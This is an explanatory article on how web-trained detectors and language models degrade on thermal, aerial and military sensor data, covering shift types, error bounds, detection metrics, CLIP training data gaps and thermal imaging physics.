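# Domain shift from web training data to degraded combat sensors

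## What domain shift is and how it is measured

Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. It causes problems for spam filters and driver-assistance systems, but military sensing is an extreme case because today's large models learn mostly from the public web, and combat sensors produce little data that resembles web content.

Take a small drone with a thermal camera, flying over farmland at night. On board is a detector that learned from web photographs, mostly sharp, well-lit colour pictures taken from the ground. The operator types "person" and "truck". The camera delivers grey patches whose brightness follows heat, with no colour and hardly any texture, and a man lying in a ditch is a pale smear a few pixels long. The detector may draw two boxes round one truck, miss the man altogether, or call a warm generator a vehicle. Kim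 and An (2025), in *Contrast-Guided Cross-Modal Distillation for Thermal Object Detection*, list these same faults for thermal detection at night: duplicate boxes, missed small objects, confused classes. The fall in score can be steep, though it varies a lot. Ranasinghe, Schenck and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal-Det*, ran six detectors trained on RGB images (ordinary colour images) on thermal pictures, with no thermal training at all. The best of them, Grounding DINO, scored 8.1 out of 100 on one thermal dataset and 48.2 on another. (Neither consists of drone footage, so the farmland case could go better or worse.)

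A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, mostly from the web, that developers then adapt to many tasks. A vision-language model takes images and text together and either answers in text or scores how well the two match. An object detector draws a rectangle around each object in an image, names the object's class and gives a confidence score.

The detector over the farmland combines the last two. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) explains that such open-vocabulary detectors build on models trained on hundreds of millions of image–text pairs. A text encoder converts "truck" into a list of numbers, an image encoder does the same for each region of the picture, and the detector reports the regions whose numbers are close to the word's. Researchers call this use zero-shot because it requires no labelled trucks for the task. But the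 match depends on how trucks look in photographs. A view from straight above hides a truck's wheels and side profile, and a thermal camera doesn't show its paint or headlamps either.

Domain shift bears on a dispute about autonomous weapons. Critics say that machines cannot understand a battlefield, and they draw moral and legal conclusions from that. Others answer that machine common sense is improving, but this assumes that the model can interpret the sensor data. A system cannot apply knowledge of how wounded people behave to a person it has not detected. Reasoning tests do not check this assumption. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov et al., 2025) argues that such tests alone do not measure how well a model handles tasks unlike its training data. On the paper's collection of 100 datasets, chosen for concepts and sensors that are rare on the web, Grounding DINO scored about 16, compared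 with 49.2 on a more familiar benchmark.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Write $X$ for the input (here an image) and $Y$ for its correct label. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$, that is, in how often each image occurs together with each label. The joint distribution splits in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

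and the named kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, $P(X)$, changes, but the relationship between an image and its label, $P(Y \mid X)$, does not. For example, an army might replace the cameras on its drones, which changes how tanks look in the images but not what counts as a tank. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) comes close to isolating this case, using recordings of the same drone flights from two thermal cameras. On the second camera's images, a detector trained on that camera scored 69.0, while one trained on the first camera scored 45.9. Oddly, swapping the cameras' roles lowered the score by only about one point, from 62.5 to 61.4. The cameras also differed in viewpoint, resolution and field of view, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

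Label shift changes how common each class is, $P(Y)$, while each class looks as it did before. Suppose half the vehicles in the training images were armoured, and the drone now patrols a supply road where nearly everything is a civilian lorry. Bayes' theorem gives the repair. Multiply the model's probability for each class by the ratio of the new frequency to the old one,

$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

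and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The catch is that someone must know the new frequencies, and in the field often nobody does.

In concept shift, the correct label for the same appearance changes, so $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. For example, if an army captures enemy tanks and uses them in battle, the tanks look the same but "hostile" is now the wrong label. A better camera would not fix this error. *Shift Happens* calls concept shift hard to adapt to because the relation between image and label has changed in an unknown way.

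Real changes mix the three, which can be hard to tell apart. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the usual definitions of covariate shift and label shift overlap, so the same change can satisfy both. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two. A unit with weeks of unlabelled thermal video is in roughly that position, because it can tell that the pictures have changed but not which correction to apply.

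### A bound on the error

How badly can a model do after a shift? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit for the simplest case, a model $h$ that answers yes or no. Call the conditions of training the source domain $S$ and the conditions of use the target domain $T$ ("target" here has nothing to do with attack). Then

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

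Here $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the model's error rate in the target domain and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ its error rate in the source domain. (The version for finite samples adds a term that shrinks as the samples grow.)

The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how much the source and target domains differ with respect to a class of models, $\mathcal{H}$. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two fractions across all pairs of models, and it doesn't depend on the images' labels. To estimate this sort of divergence, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more accurate the classifier is, the further apart the domains are.

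The joint error $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that a single model can achieve, and $h^*$ is the model that achieves it.

The bound follows from combining three inequalities. The error of $h$ in the target domain is at most the error of $h^*$ there plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree there. That disagreement rate exceeds the rate in the source domain by at most half the divergence. The disagreement rate in the source domain is at most the sum of the errors of $h$ and $h^*$ in that domain.

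In an invented example where the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 0.20 and the joint error is 4%, the target error is at most 29%, and it may well be lower. For web photographs against thermal images, the bound is probably useless as an estimate. Almost any image classifier can tell the two apart, so half the divergence is close to 1 and the bound is about 100% or higher, which is true of any model. The theorem also applies to yes-or-no classification, not to detection scores. It is used here to separate the causes of failure.

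More web photographs can lower the source error without changing the other terms. Adding thermal images to the training set can lower the divergence, because they move the source domain towards the target. If the new images are labelled, training can also use those labels directly. Ben-David and colleagues show that when labelled target data has a weight of $\alpha$ in the training objective, the penalty for the mismatch is proportional to $1-\alpha$.

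Mixing datasets can increase false alarms, though. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Generalizable Infrared Small Target Detection*, trained five infrared detectors on a mixture of datasets from different sensors. On one of the test sets, four of the five gave more false alarms than after training on a single dataset. Forcing the two domains to look alike inside the model can also raise the joint error $\lambda$ even as it lowers the divergence. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a case where a method of this kind produced features with a much higher joint error than an ordinary pre-trained network.

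### Unfamiliar data and lost information

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that when $\lambda$ is large, no single model does well in both domains, so training on the source alone cannot be expected to find a good one. $\lambda$ can be large for two reasons. The domains may contradict each other, as with the captured tanks, in which case labelled data from the target domain can still teach the model the new rule. Or the sensor may have lost the information that separates one class from another, in which case no amount of labelling helps.

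Suppose a person and a rock have the same temperature and, at a given distance, the same outline, so their image patches look identical. If 30% of such patches are people, the best possible rule is to answer "rock" every time, which is wrong 30% of the time. A larger model given only that patch cannot get below this error rate.

A detector can fail on thermal images for two reasons. The images may be unfamiliar, meaning that they contain the information needed to detect an object but the model has not learned to use it, or that information may have been lost. Thermal images in themselves are largely a problem of unfamiliarity. *HIT-UAV* (2022), a dataset of 2,898 thermal images taken from drones, reports that standard detectors do exceptionally well on people and vehicles once they have trained on such images.

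Thermal crossover is another matter. This is the state in which an object and its background reach about the same temperature, so that the contrast between them fades. Lenhard and colleagues found that a detector missed 37.7% of drones without crossover and 65.3% with it. Unfamiliarity cannot explain much of that, since the detector had trained on the same dataset, where crossover affects more than half of the annotated drones. (The comparison is not airtight: the authors could not fully separate crossover from the other things that make a drone hard to find.)

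According to Lenhard and colleagues, thermal cameras typically record 12 to 16 bits per pixel (4,096 to 65,536 levels) but lose some of that information when they reduce it to 8 bits (256 levels) for display and storage. Datasets seldom document the mapping, and without it researchers generally cannot recover the original signal.

Losing detail can also turn a mild kind of shift into a nasty one. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) examines whether covariate shift survives when the inputs carry less information. In general it need not. Let $x$ be the full image and $z$ the blurred version that reaches the model. Then

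$$P(y \mid z) = \sum_x P(y \mid x)\,P(x \mid z)$$

so the meaning of a blurred image depends on which sharp images tend to lie behind it. Up close, a tank and a lorry look different everywhere in the world. At a few pixels each they are the same warm blob, and "blob means tank", a sound rule on a training range full of tanks, is a terrible one on a road full of lorries. What began as a change in the pictures has become a change in what the pictures mean.

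Information is "lost" only relative to a particular input. An earlier frame, a second sensor or a radio report may supply the missing fact, and reasoning from context could be useful in such cases.

### Precision, recall, box overlap and mAP

A detector's errors are measured by precision, the share of its reported boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of the real objects that it finds. A detector can have high precision and very low recall, or the reverse. In a test by Tsourveloudis on aerial images, one configuration of Grounding DINO reported 2,174 boxes, of which 2,014 were correct, so its precision was 92.6%. The images contained 86,558 objects, so its recall was 2.3%.

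Whether a box counts as correct depends on its overlap with the box that a human annotator drew. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Let the annotator's box round a standing person be 10 pixels wide and 20 tall, and let the detector's box be the same size but 3 pixels too far to the right. They share 7 × 20 = 140 pixels and together cover 260, so the IoU is 0.54. That passes the common threshold of 0.5. Shift the box by 5 pixels and the IoU drops to 0.33, a miss at 0.5 but a hit at the looser 0.25. For a person ten times larger in each direction, the 3-pixel slip would leave an IoU of 0.94. Small objects are unforgiving. (Tsourveloudis used a different rule, which asks how much of the object the box covers.)

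Mean average precision, or mAP, folds all of this into one number. Suppose that a set of images shows four people and the detector reports five boxes. Rank the boxes from most to least confident, and work out precision and recall again after each one:

| Box | What it contains | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | person | 100% | 25% |
| 2 | person | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | warm rock | 67% | 50% |
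| 4 | person | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | animal | 60% | 75% |

Average precision is the sum of the precision at each person found, with zero for each person missed, divided by the total number of people, which here gives (100 + 100 + 75 + 0) / 4 = 68.75. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all classes, so if trucks score 40, the detector's mAP is about 54.

The two-camera scores above use an IoU threshold of 0.25, while the *Thermal-Det* scores are averages over stricter thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95, so the two sets cannot be compared directly. Strict thresholds also lower a model's score when its training and test images were labelled under different conventions. Some annotators draw the box tightly around a drone's body, and others include the arms and propellers.

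mAP is calculated over a detector's whole ranking of boxes, including those with such low confidence that no operator would want to see them. An mAP of 75 therefore does not mean that the detector finds three objects in four. One detector in the study by Lenhard and colleagues had an mAP of 74.7 but missed 53.7% of the drones at the confidence setting they chose for counting errors.

### The share of the gap closed

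A remedy such as fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset) may add ten points of mAP. Whether that is a lot depends on how many points there were to gain. Let $Z$ be the score without the remedy, $R$ the score with it, and $F$ the score after full training on real data from the target domain. Then

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{R - Z}{F - Z}$$

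In *Visual Modality Prompt for Adapting Vision-Language Object Detectors*, Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2024) tested YOLO-World, a web-trained detector. On thermal night images of pedestrians, it scored 53.2 zero-shot, 64.8 after fine-tuning of only its final layers (the "head"), and 67.7 after fine-tuning of the whole model. Tuning the head therefore closed 11.6 of the 14.5 points between zero-shot and full fine-tuning, or 80% of the gap. On depth images, where each pixel records a distance, the scores were 3.0, 12.0 and 33.6, so tuning the head closed 29% of the gap. The share also depends on the detector. For Grounding DINO on the same thermal images, tuning the head closed only 14%.

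The ratio is misleading unless $F$ reflects what training on real recordings would achieve. *Unlocking Thermal Aerial Imaging* (2025) reports a score of 42.9 for a drone detector trained on visible-light images and 99.5 for one trained on synthetically enhanced thermal images. But the test images appear to come from the same enhanced collection, so 99.5 is weak evidence of how well a detector trained on real recordings would perform. The ratio is also unreliable when $F$ and $Z$ are close, because a point or two of noise can change it greatly.

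The gap covers only the loss that real training data can recover. Information that the sensor lost lowers $F$ too, so the gap excludes it. On those depth images, closing the whole gap would still leave YOLO-World at 33.6 out of 100.

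## What web images and text leave out

Without adaptation, a detector's performance on thermal or drone images depends largely on its training data. Many open-vocabulary detectors, including YOLO-World, use the text encoder from CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. Much of what these detectors miss stems from how CLIP was trained.

### How image–text training works

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the web, each paired with its accompanying text. They searched for pairs whose text matched one of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. The cap keeps common subjects, such as cats and weddings, from dominating the dataset, but it can't add images for queries with few matches.

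Training goes batch by batch. A batch holds $N$ pairs (32,768 in CLIP's case). CLIP's image encoder and text encoder convert the images and captions into vectors (lists of numbers). The program then computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of every image with every caption. In the resulting $N \times N$ table, only the $N$ entries on the diagonal belong to true pairs. If image $i$ has similarity $s_{ik}$ to caption $k$, its loss is

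$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

which is small when the image's own caption stands out from all the others. The program computes the same loss for each caption against all the images, averages the two, and adjusts both encoders to lower the result. The temperature $\tau$, which training also adjusts, sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), CLIP took this form of loss from earlier work on image–text pairs.

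An invented batch has three image-caption pairs: a tank on parade, a dog on a beach and a red bus. The tank picture has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption, 0.1 to the dog's and 0.2 to the bus's. With $\tau = 0.1$, the probability of the right caption is $e^3/(e^3+e^1+e^2)$, or 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. The next adjustment moves the tank picture towards its own caption and away from the other two, mostly from the bus's because its similarity was higher than the dog's.

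The model has to learn only what separates a picture's caption from the others in its batch. Learning to tell a T-72 from a T-62, two Soviet tanks of similar shape, helps only when both appear in the same batch. If 1,000 of the 400 million pairs named the T-72 and another 1,000 named the T-62, a T-72 picture would share a random batch of 32,768 pairs with a T-62 caption about 8% of the time. One pass through the data would give the model roughly 80 chances to learn the difference, compared with millions for cats and dogs.

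When a model is trained to match images with captions, visual details that the caption omits matter only if they help with the matching. In a parade photograph captioned "Victory Day, Moscow", the flags and the square may be better clues to the caption than the number of road wheels on the vehicles.

### What the open corpora contain

OpenAI never released CLIP's training data. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), most replications rely on the LAION collections, which include LAION-400M, with 400 million image-text pairs, and LAION-5B, with 5.85 billion. Researchers also use DataComp, another large dataset, for this purpose. Raw web pairs are very noisy, so the people who compile such datasets typically discard duplicates, very short texts, and tiny or corrupted images.

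Dataset builders may also use CLIP itself as a filter. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that the image-text pairs in LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, were filtered with OpenAI's CLIP models. This filter keeps a pair only if CLIP rates the image and text as a good match. A thermal image with an accurate caption could fail because CLIP cannot match the two, and the next model would then not train on it either. How often this happens is unclear.

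There seems to be no published count of thermal or military images in LAION. For views from above there is an estimate. *SkyScript* (2023) describes a classifier that separates remote-sensing images (pictures of the ground from satellites and aircraft) from everything else. Run over the 2.3 billion images of LAION-2B, it picked out 726,000, or about 0.03%. Even that may be too many. The classifier was right on 99.96% of its test images, but an error rate of 0.04% over 2.3 billion images would produce some 920,000 mistakes, more than the whole haul. (The test set had only about 5,200 images, so nobody can pin down an error rate that small.)

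The satellite pictures that do appear are also an odd sample. *From LAION-5B to LAION-EO* (2023), which describes another such extraction, notes that they are on the web because internet users, who are not necessarily experts, found them meaningful. Only 40.1% of the captions in the extracted set are in English.

Infrared datasets are much smaller than web datasets. *InfMAE* (2024) collected about 500,000 infrared images from various websites to train an infrared foundation model. Many were near-identical frames from the same video, and 305,241 images remained after cleaning. LAION-5B has about 19,000 times as many images, each with text. Captioned infrared datasets are smaller still. The training set of *MonoIR-RS* (2026), for infrared remote sensing, has 48,616 records. Its test set began with 10,000, but the clean version omits 280 whose image file paths contained "rgb", which suggests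 that they were ordinary colour pictures. *T-CLIP* (2026), which adapts CLIP to thermal images, used a captioning program because the thermal datasets lacked suitable captions.

Detectors also learn from smaller datasets in which people have drawn boxes around the objects. Two of the most common are COCO, with 328,000 images and 91 classes, and Objects365, with 600,000 training images and 365 classes. Low-light images are rare here too. *Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset* (2018) put them at under 2% of the images in COCO and two other standard datasets, ImageNet and PASCAL VOC.

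*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens et al., 2026) tested detectors trained on COCO, Objects365 and similar datasets on 3,316 frames from military sites in France and Norway. The footage was not public, so no detector could have trained on it. The paper's list of Objects365 classes that could count as vehicles includes rickshaws, hot-air balloons and Formula 1 cars but no tank. The researchers merged all vehicles, military and civilian, into one class, so a detector only had to label a tank as a vehicle. The best detector still reached an average precision of only 29.3 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. It scored 29.7 on ground footage and 18.7 on aerial footage, which fits the ground-level viewpoint of most of its training images. But all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so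 viewpoint was not the only difference.

Some errors are easy to trace to the training data. Human annotators include the gun barrel when they draw a box round a tank, but the detectors sometimes left it out, as if the tank were a lorry. The overlap between the two boxes could then be too small to count as a correct detection. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that this matters much to an operator, who mainly needs to know that the vehicle is there.

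These counts may not hold for closed frontier models. Their developers don't publish the training data, and they may have licensed or bought collections that no open corpus contains. Outsiders can test such a model on thermal images, but they can't tell whether a good score comes from generalisation or from thermal images in the training set.

### Concept frequency and accuracy

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how much less accurate CLIP models are on concepts that are rare in their training data. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects such as "goldfish", from 27 test datasets. For each concept, they counted the training pairs whose caption contained the word and whose image, according to an automatic tagging model, showed the thing. They then compared this count with the models' accuracy on that concept.

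Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the count:

$$A(f) \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

where $f$ is the number of matching pairs, $A$ is the accuracy, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and its training set. Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds about the same number of points. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, for a small model trained on 3 million pairs and for two models trained on LAION-400M.

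| Matching pairs in the training set | Small model, 3 million pairs | ViT-B-32, LAION-400M | ViT-L-14 (larger), LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 13.9 | 46.4 | 58.9 |
| 10–100 | 20.2 | 50.5 | 62.4 |
| 100–1,000 | 32.9 | 56.0 | 67.6 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 44.3 | 65.0 | 76.7 |

ViT-B-32 gains 18.6 points over three tenfold increases in the number of pairs, so $b$ is about 6.2. A vehicle type that appears in 500 pairs and scores 56% would therefore need about 50,000 pairs to reach 68%, if the trend holds that far. That many pairs are easy to find for a common car, but there may not be 50,000 captioned pictures of a particular jamming vehicle anywhere.

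The larger model scores about 12 points higher in every row. Size therefore helps rare concepts about as much as common ones, and accuracy still falls almost as steeply as concepts get rarer. However, Udandarao and colleagues found that stronger models were closing the gap on a separate test of 290 of the rarest concepts, where models scored up to 20 points lower than on the standard ImageNet test.

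The correlation between a concept's frequency and a model's accuracy on it could have other explanations. Rare concepts might be harder to recognize, since many are bird species or airliner types that look alike. Or models might do well on common concepts because the training set contains near-copies of the test images. Udandarao and colleagues tested the second explanation by removing the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a training set of 200 million. Accuracy fell overall, but the correlation remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial images with a different mix of concepts. Experiments that change the frequency give better evidence that frequency itself matters. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) reports that showing a model rare concepts more often during training raised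 accuracy on them, with a negligible loss on common ones, even though the model saw half as many samples as the one it was compared with.

Accuracy doesn't always rise with a concept's frequency in the training data. Udandarao and colleagues also found that some frequent classes did badly, which they blame on words with several meanings, such as "watch" and "bear". "Tank" must be another, given fish tanks and tank tops. Their counts are also unreliable for rare concepts. With ViT-B-32, concepts that they never found in LAION-400M scored 47.4%, slightly better than those they found one to ten times, so their search presumably missed some concepts that were there.

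How far can a model make up for rare combinations by putting together parts that it knows? Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP models on photographs whose objects had each appeared in training, but never all together. The models did almost as well on these as on familiar combinations. What predicted success was the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies,

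$$f_{\text{avg}} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} f(o_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

so that an object with a million examples and one with a hundred average out at 10,000. The rare object drags the pair down.

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) is less encouraging. In its artificial test images, CLIP recognised the same objects less accurately when they appeared beside objects they are rarely seen with, and accuracy differed by 14 percentage points between the rarest and most common pairings. The two results do not quite contradict each other, because Wiedemer and colleagues tested a different task, matching real photographs to captions. But a battlefield full of debris and improvised vehicles contains many unusual pairings of objects.

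For closed models, researchers have to use a substitute for the missing training-data counts. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) finds a correlation between how often emotion words occur in a large body of text and how well Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL recognise each emotion. This is weaker evidence, because word frequency in general text only approximates what the models trained on.

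All of these studies count what an image shows and ignore what kind of camera took it. Trucks are a very common concept, but trucks seen in thermal infrared are very rare, and no one has plotted how performance changes with counts of that second kind. If a model could combine a known object with an unfamiliar look as easily as it combines two objects, thermal images might reduce its performance only slightly. Wiedemer and colleagues expect their result to extend to pairings such as texture and shape, but they did not test it. The low zero-shot scores on some thermal datasets suggest that models often fail to combine a known object with an unfamiliar look, and later measurements of CLIP on thermal images provide direct evidence on this question.

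### Pictures of war on the web

The web does contain a great many tanks. The trouble is which moments of a tank's life get there. Let $P_{\text{world}}(x)$ be how often a scene $x$ occurs and $s(x)$ the chance that somebody photographs it and publishes the picture with some text. Then

$$P_{\text{web}}(x) \propto P_{\text{world}}(x)\, s(x)$$

Say that a tank spends 1% of its time on display and 99% in a shed, under a net or in the field, and that a display scene is 100 times as likely to end up online. About half of the web's pictures of that tank will then show it on display. (The numbers are invented, but the real ones could easily be more lopsided.)

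In display scenes such as parades and museums, the vehicle is clean and complete, the light is good, and the photographer stands a few metres away at eye level. The vehicle has no branches tied to its turret and no cage welded over it. Museums also favour old models. Press photographers go to the front, but editors choose pictures that will interest readers. Burnt-out wrecks and faces are therefore likely to be over-represented, while intact vehicles half hidden at two kilometres are probably seldom published.

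The captions have a related bias. A press caption typically names the place, date and event, but a sensor operator would want to know the vehicle type, whether it is crewed and moving, its distance and the kind of camera that recorded it. Even ordinary captions often fail to describe the picture. Udandarao and colleagues found that image and text shared no recognisable concept in 36% of 15 million pairs from the photo site Flickr, and a manual check gave about the same figure. They think this is because Flickr users write about the occasion and seldom describe what is visible. In LAION-400M, after filtering, the mismatch rate was 5%.

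Image generators also cover military subjects poorly. *Generative AI methods for synthesis of image data to train AI*, by Fokkinga, Eker and colleagues, attributes this to the lack of relevant training examples.

Strike videos come much closer to what a combat sensor records, since many are filmed by drones, but people cut them before posting. A published clip usually shows a hit. It is much less likely to show the twenty minutes of empty treeline before it, or a figure that the operator watched and left alone. This selection can cause label shift, a difference between the proportions of each class in the training data and in the field. Suppose 95% of the people in such clips are soldiers, but only half of the people in the area where the drone now flies are. If a figure is too blurred to tell either way, a model trained on the clips will still rate it 95% likely to be a soldier, because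 that is the proportion it learned.

Developers are using this footage anyway. *Russian team ‘misused’ Claude AI to train a killer drone*, a September 2026 CNA commentary by the researcher John Heckman, describes a case from a threat report by the AI company Anthropic. A small team in Russia, probably freelance, trained targeting software for attack drones on scraped videos of combat in Ukraine, which it had sorted into "enemy" and "friendly". The software could select a target, including a person, and trigger the explosive without a human confirming the strike. Anthropic's report does not specify where the videos came from, but Heckman lists possible sources, including soldiers' Telegram channels, strike compilations and journalists' archives.

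The case shows that people scrape combat footage for training, but the commentary does not report the resulting accuracy, and there is reason to doubt that it would be high. Both armies in that war use tanks of the same Soviet designs, so the label "enemy" may depend on a painted marking or on which side posted the clip. If it depends on who posted the clip, a model could learn to recognise the logo in the corner of the video.

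Heckman also mentions that an American company, Enabled Intelligence, has packaged more than 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage for sale as military training data, and that OCHI, a Ukrainian drone video system, has collected well over 2 million hours since 2022. Some military developers may therefore have plenty of combat images even though the open corpora have few.

### Military text

Language models also face a domain gap, because they learn from web prose that spells things out for strangers, while field reports are terse. A report might read "2x BMP static treeline, 3 pax dismounted", which means that two infantry fighting vehicles are standing at the edge of a wood and three people have got out. The report has no redundancy, so one wrong character can change its meaning. Radio speech adds call signs, interruptions and noise, and a speech recogniser has to transcribe it before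 a language model can read it.

The US Army ran into a mild form of this problem in 2022, when analysts at a large Army experiment used an open model to summarise documents. Ruiz and Sell (2024) report in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* that the model handled jargon and descriptions of equipment poorly. Their research centre then built TRACLM, a series of language models fine-tuned on more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications. These contained about 80 million tokens (word fragments), whereas training a model of TRACLM's size from scratch takes trillions. For the third version, the centre used a larger model to convert the publications into some 500,000 questions and answers, added 300,000 general ones, and trained the open model Mistral 7B on the combined set in 26 hours.

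One example shows what TRACLM's training added. The question was about supplying an armoured brigade with "Class III and Class V". TRACLM's answer correctly defined the terms as fuel and ammunition, while the answer from Zephyr, another fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, defined them as consumables and repair parts. Zephyr's error is worrying because its answer reads just as fluently.

Ruiz and Sell also built MilBench, a set of tests. The table gives percentages for questions from Army officer education, for judging whether one sentence follows another in Army text, and for MMLU, a general knowledge test.

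| Model | Officer education | Next sentence | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACLM, third version | 69.9 | 85.6 | 61.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 60.8 | 75.1 | 52.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct (much larger) | 70.3 | 57.9 | 68.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 59.5 | 66.6 |

TRACLM is well ahead on the next-sentence task, but the researchers derived both such tasks and TRACLM's training text from Army doctrine, so some of the test sentences may have been in its training text. TRACLM scores nine points higher than Mistral 7B Instruct on both the officers' questions and general knowledge, which suggests that better training overall accounts for part of the gain on the officers' questions. Llama 3, a general model of about the same size with no Army training, scores three points higher than TRACLM on the officers' questions, though with 577 questions that difference could be chance.

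The Army publishes its unclassified doctrine on the open web, where developers of general models can collect it, which makes that last comparison less surprising. Doctrine is also edited prose in full sentences. MilBench contains no radio transcripts or hurried field reports, which differ most from web prose and which armies are least likely to publish. The models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are far stronger, so the gap on doctrine has probably narrowed. High scores on doctrine would still be weak evidence that a model can understand a garbled radio message.

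## Thermal images

Thermal images are scarce in web training data. They record infrared radiation that objects emit because they are warm, whereas photographs record light that objects reflect. Which objects a web-trained model can still recognise depends on how the camera turns that radiation into a picture.

### From heat to picture

All objects emit thermal radiation, and the amount rises steeply with temperature. It also depends on the surface. Emissivity, written $\varepsilon$, is the radiation that a surface emits as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would give off at the same temperature. Skin, soil, leaves and most paints have emissivities of about 0.9 or more, while polished metal can be below 0.1. A surface with low emissivity acts as a mirror for infrared, so bare metal partly shows the temperature of whatever it faces. The air then absorbs some of the radiation on its way to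 the camera and adds some of its own. The camera receives

$$L = \tau\left[\varepsilon B(T) + (1-\varepsilon)\,B(T_{\text{env}})\right] + (1-\tau)\,B(T_{\text{air}})$$

where $B(T)$ is the radiation of a perfect emitter at temperature $T$ in the camera's range of wavelengths, $T_{\text{env}}$ is the temperature of the surroundings that the surface reflects, and $\tau$ is the fraction of radiation that gets through the air.

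Two steel plates at 20 °C, one painted ($\varepsilon = 0.95$) and one bare ($\varepsilon = 0.3$), both reflect a clear sky that radiates like a surface at −20 °C. At close range, and treating $B$ as linear over these temperatures, the painted plate appears to be at 18 °C and the bare one at −8 °C, a difference of 26 degrees even though they are equally warm. *T-CLIP* gives the everyday example of road lines, which can show up in a thermal image because their material emits differently from the asphalt, not because they are white or yellow.

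Air transmits the same fraction $\tau$ of the radiation from an object and from the ground beside it, so the contrast between them is also multiplied by $\tau$. If 80% of the radiation gets through each kilometre of air, about half the contrast remains after three kilometres.

In an uncooled camera, each pixel of the detector is a tiny plate whose electrical resistance changes as it warms. Cooled cameras count photons instead. They cost more and pick up fainter differences. Either way, the camera has to squeeze the readings into 256 grey levels for display. It does this by automatic gain control. The simplest version stretches the range from the coldest value in the scene, $x_{\min}$, to the warmest, $x_{\max}$, over the whole grey scale:

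$$g = 255 \cdot \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Suppose a thermal camera scales grey levels linearly from 0 at the coldest point in view to 255 at the warmest. If the scene runs from 10 °C to 30 °C, a man's face at 30 °C gets grey level 255 and the ground at 15 °C gets 64. When a burning car at 300 °C comes into view, the face drops to 18 and the ground to 4, so the man almost disappears although nothing about him has changed. Real cameras use more elaborate scaling, which ignores a few extreme pixels or gives more grey levels to the temperatures that fill most of the picture, but the man's brightness still depends on what else is in view.

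Finally, the display mode changes the pixel values a model receives, although an operator who switches modes with a button sees the same scene. White-hot shows warm things as bright, and black-hot reverses this, so a person looks like a figure in a photographic negative. False colour assigns a colour to each grey level using a table called a colour map.

### One vehicle over one night

A parked tank shows how much the picture can change while the tank itself does not. Say that at sunset, after a day in the sun, its hull is at 32 °C and the ground at 24 °C. Both cool towards 4 °C, but the hull cools faster. After $t$ hours,

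$$T_{\text{hull}} = 4 + 28\,e^{-t/4}, \qquad T_{\text{ground}} = 4 + 20\,e^{-t/8}$$

The two are equal when $t = 8 \ln 1.4$, or about 2.7 hours after sunset. This is thermal crossover. Later in the night the hull is colder than the ground, and then the crew starts the engine. (All the temperatures are invented.)

| Time | Engine deck | Hull | Ground | White-hot image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset, engine off | 32 °C | 32 °C | 24 °C | Bright tank on darker ground |
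| 2.7 hours later, engine off | 18 °C | 18 °C | 18 °C | Almost nothing |
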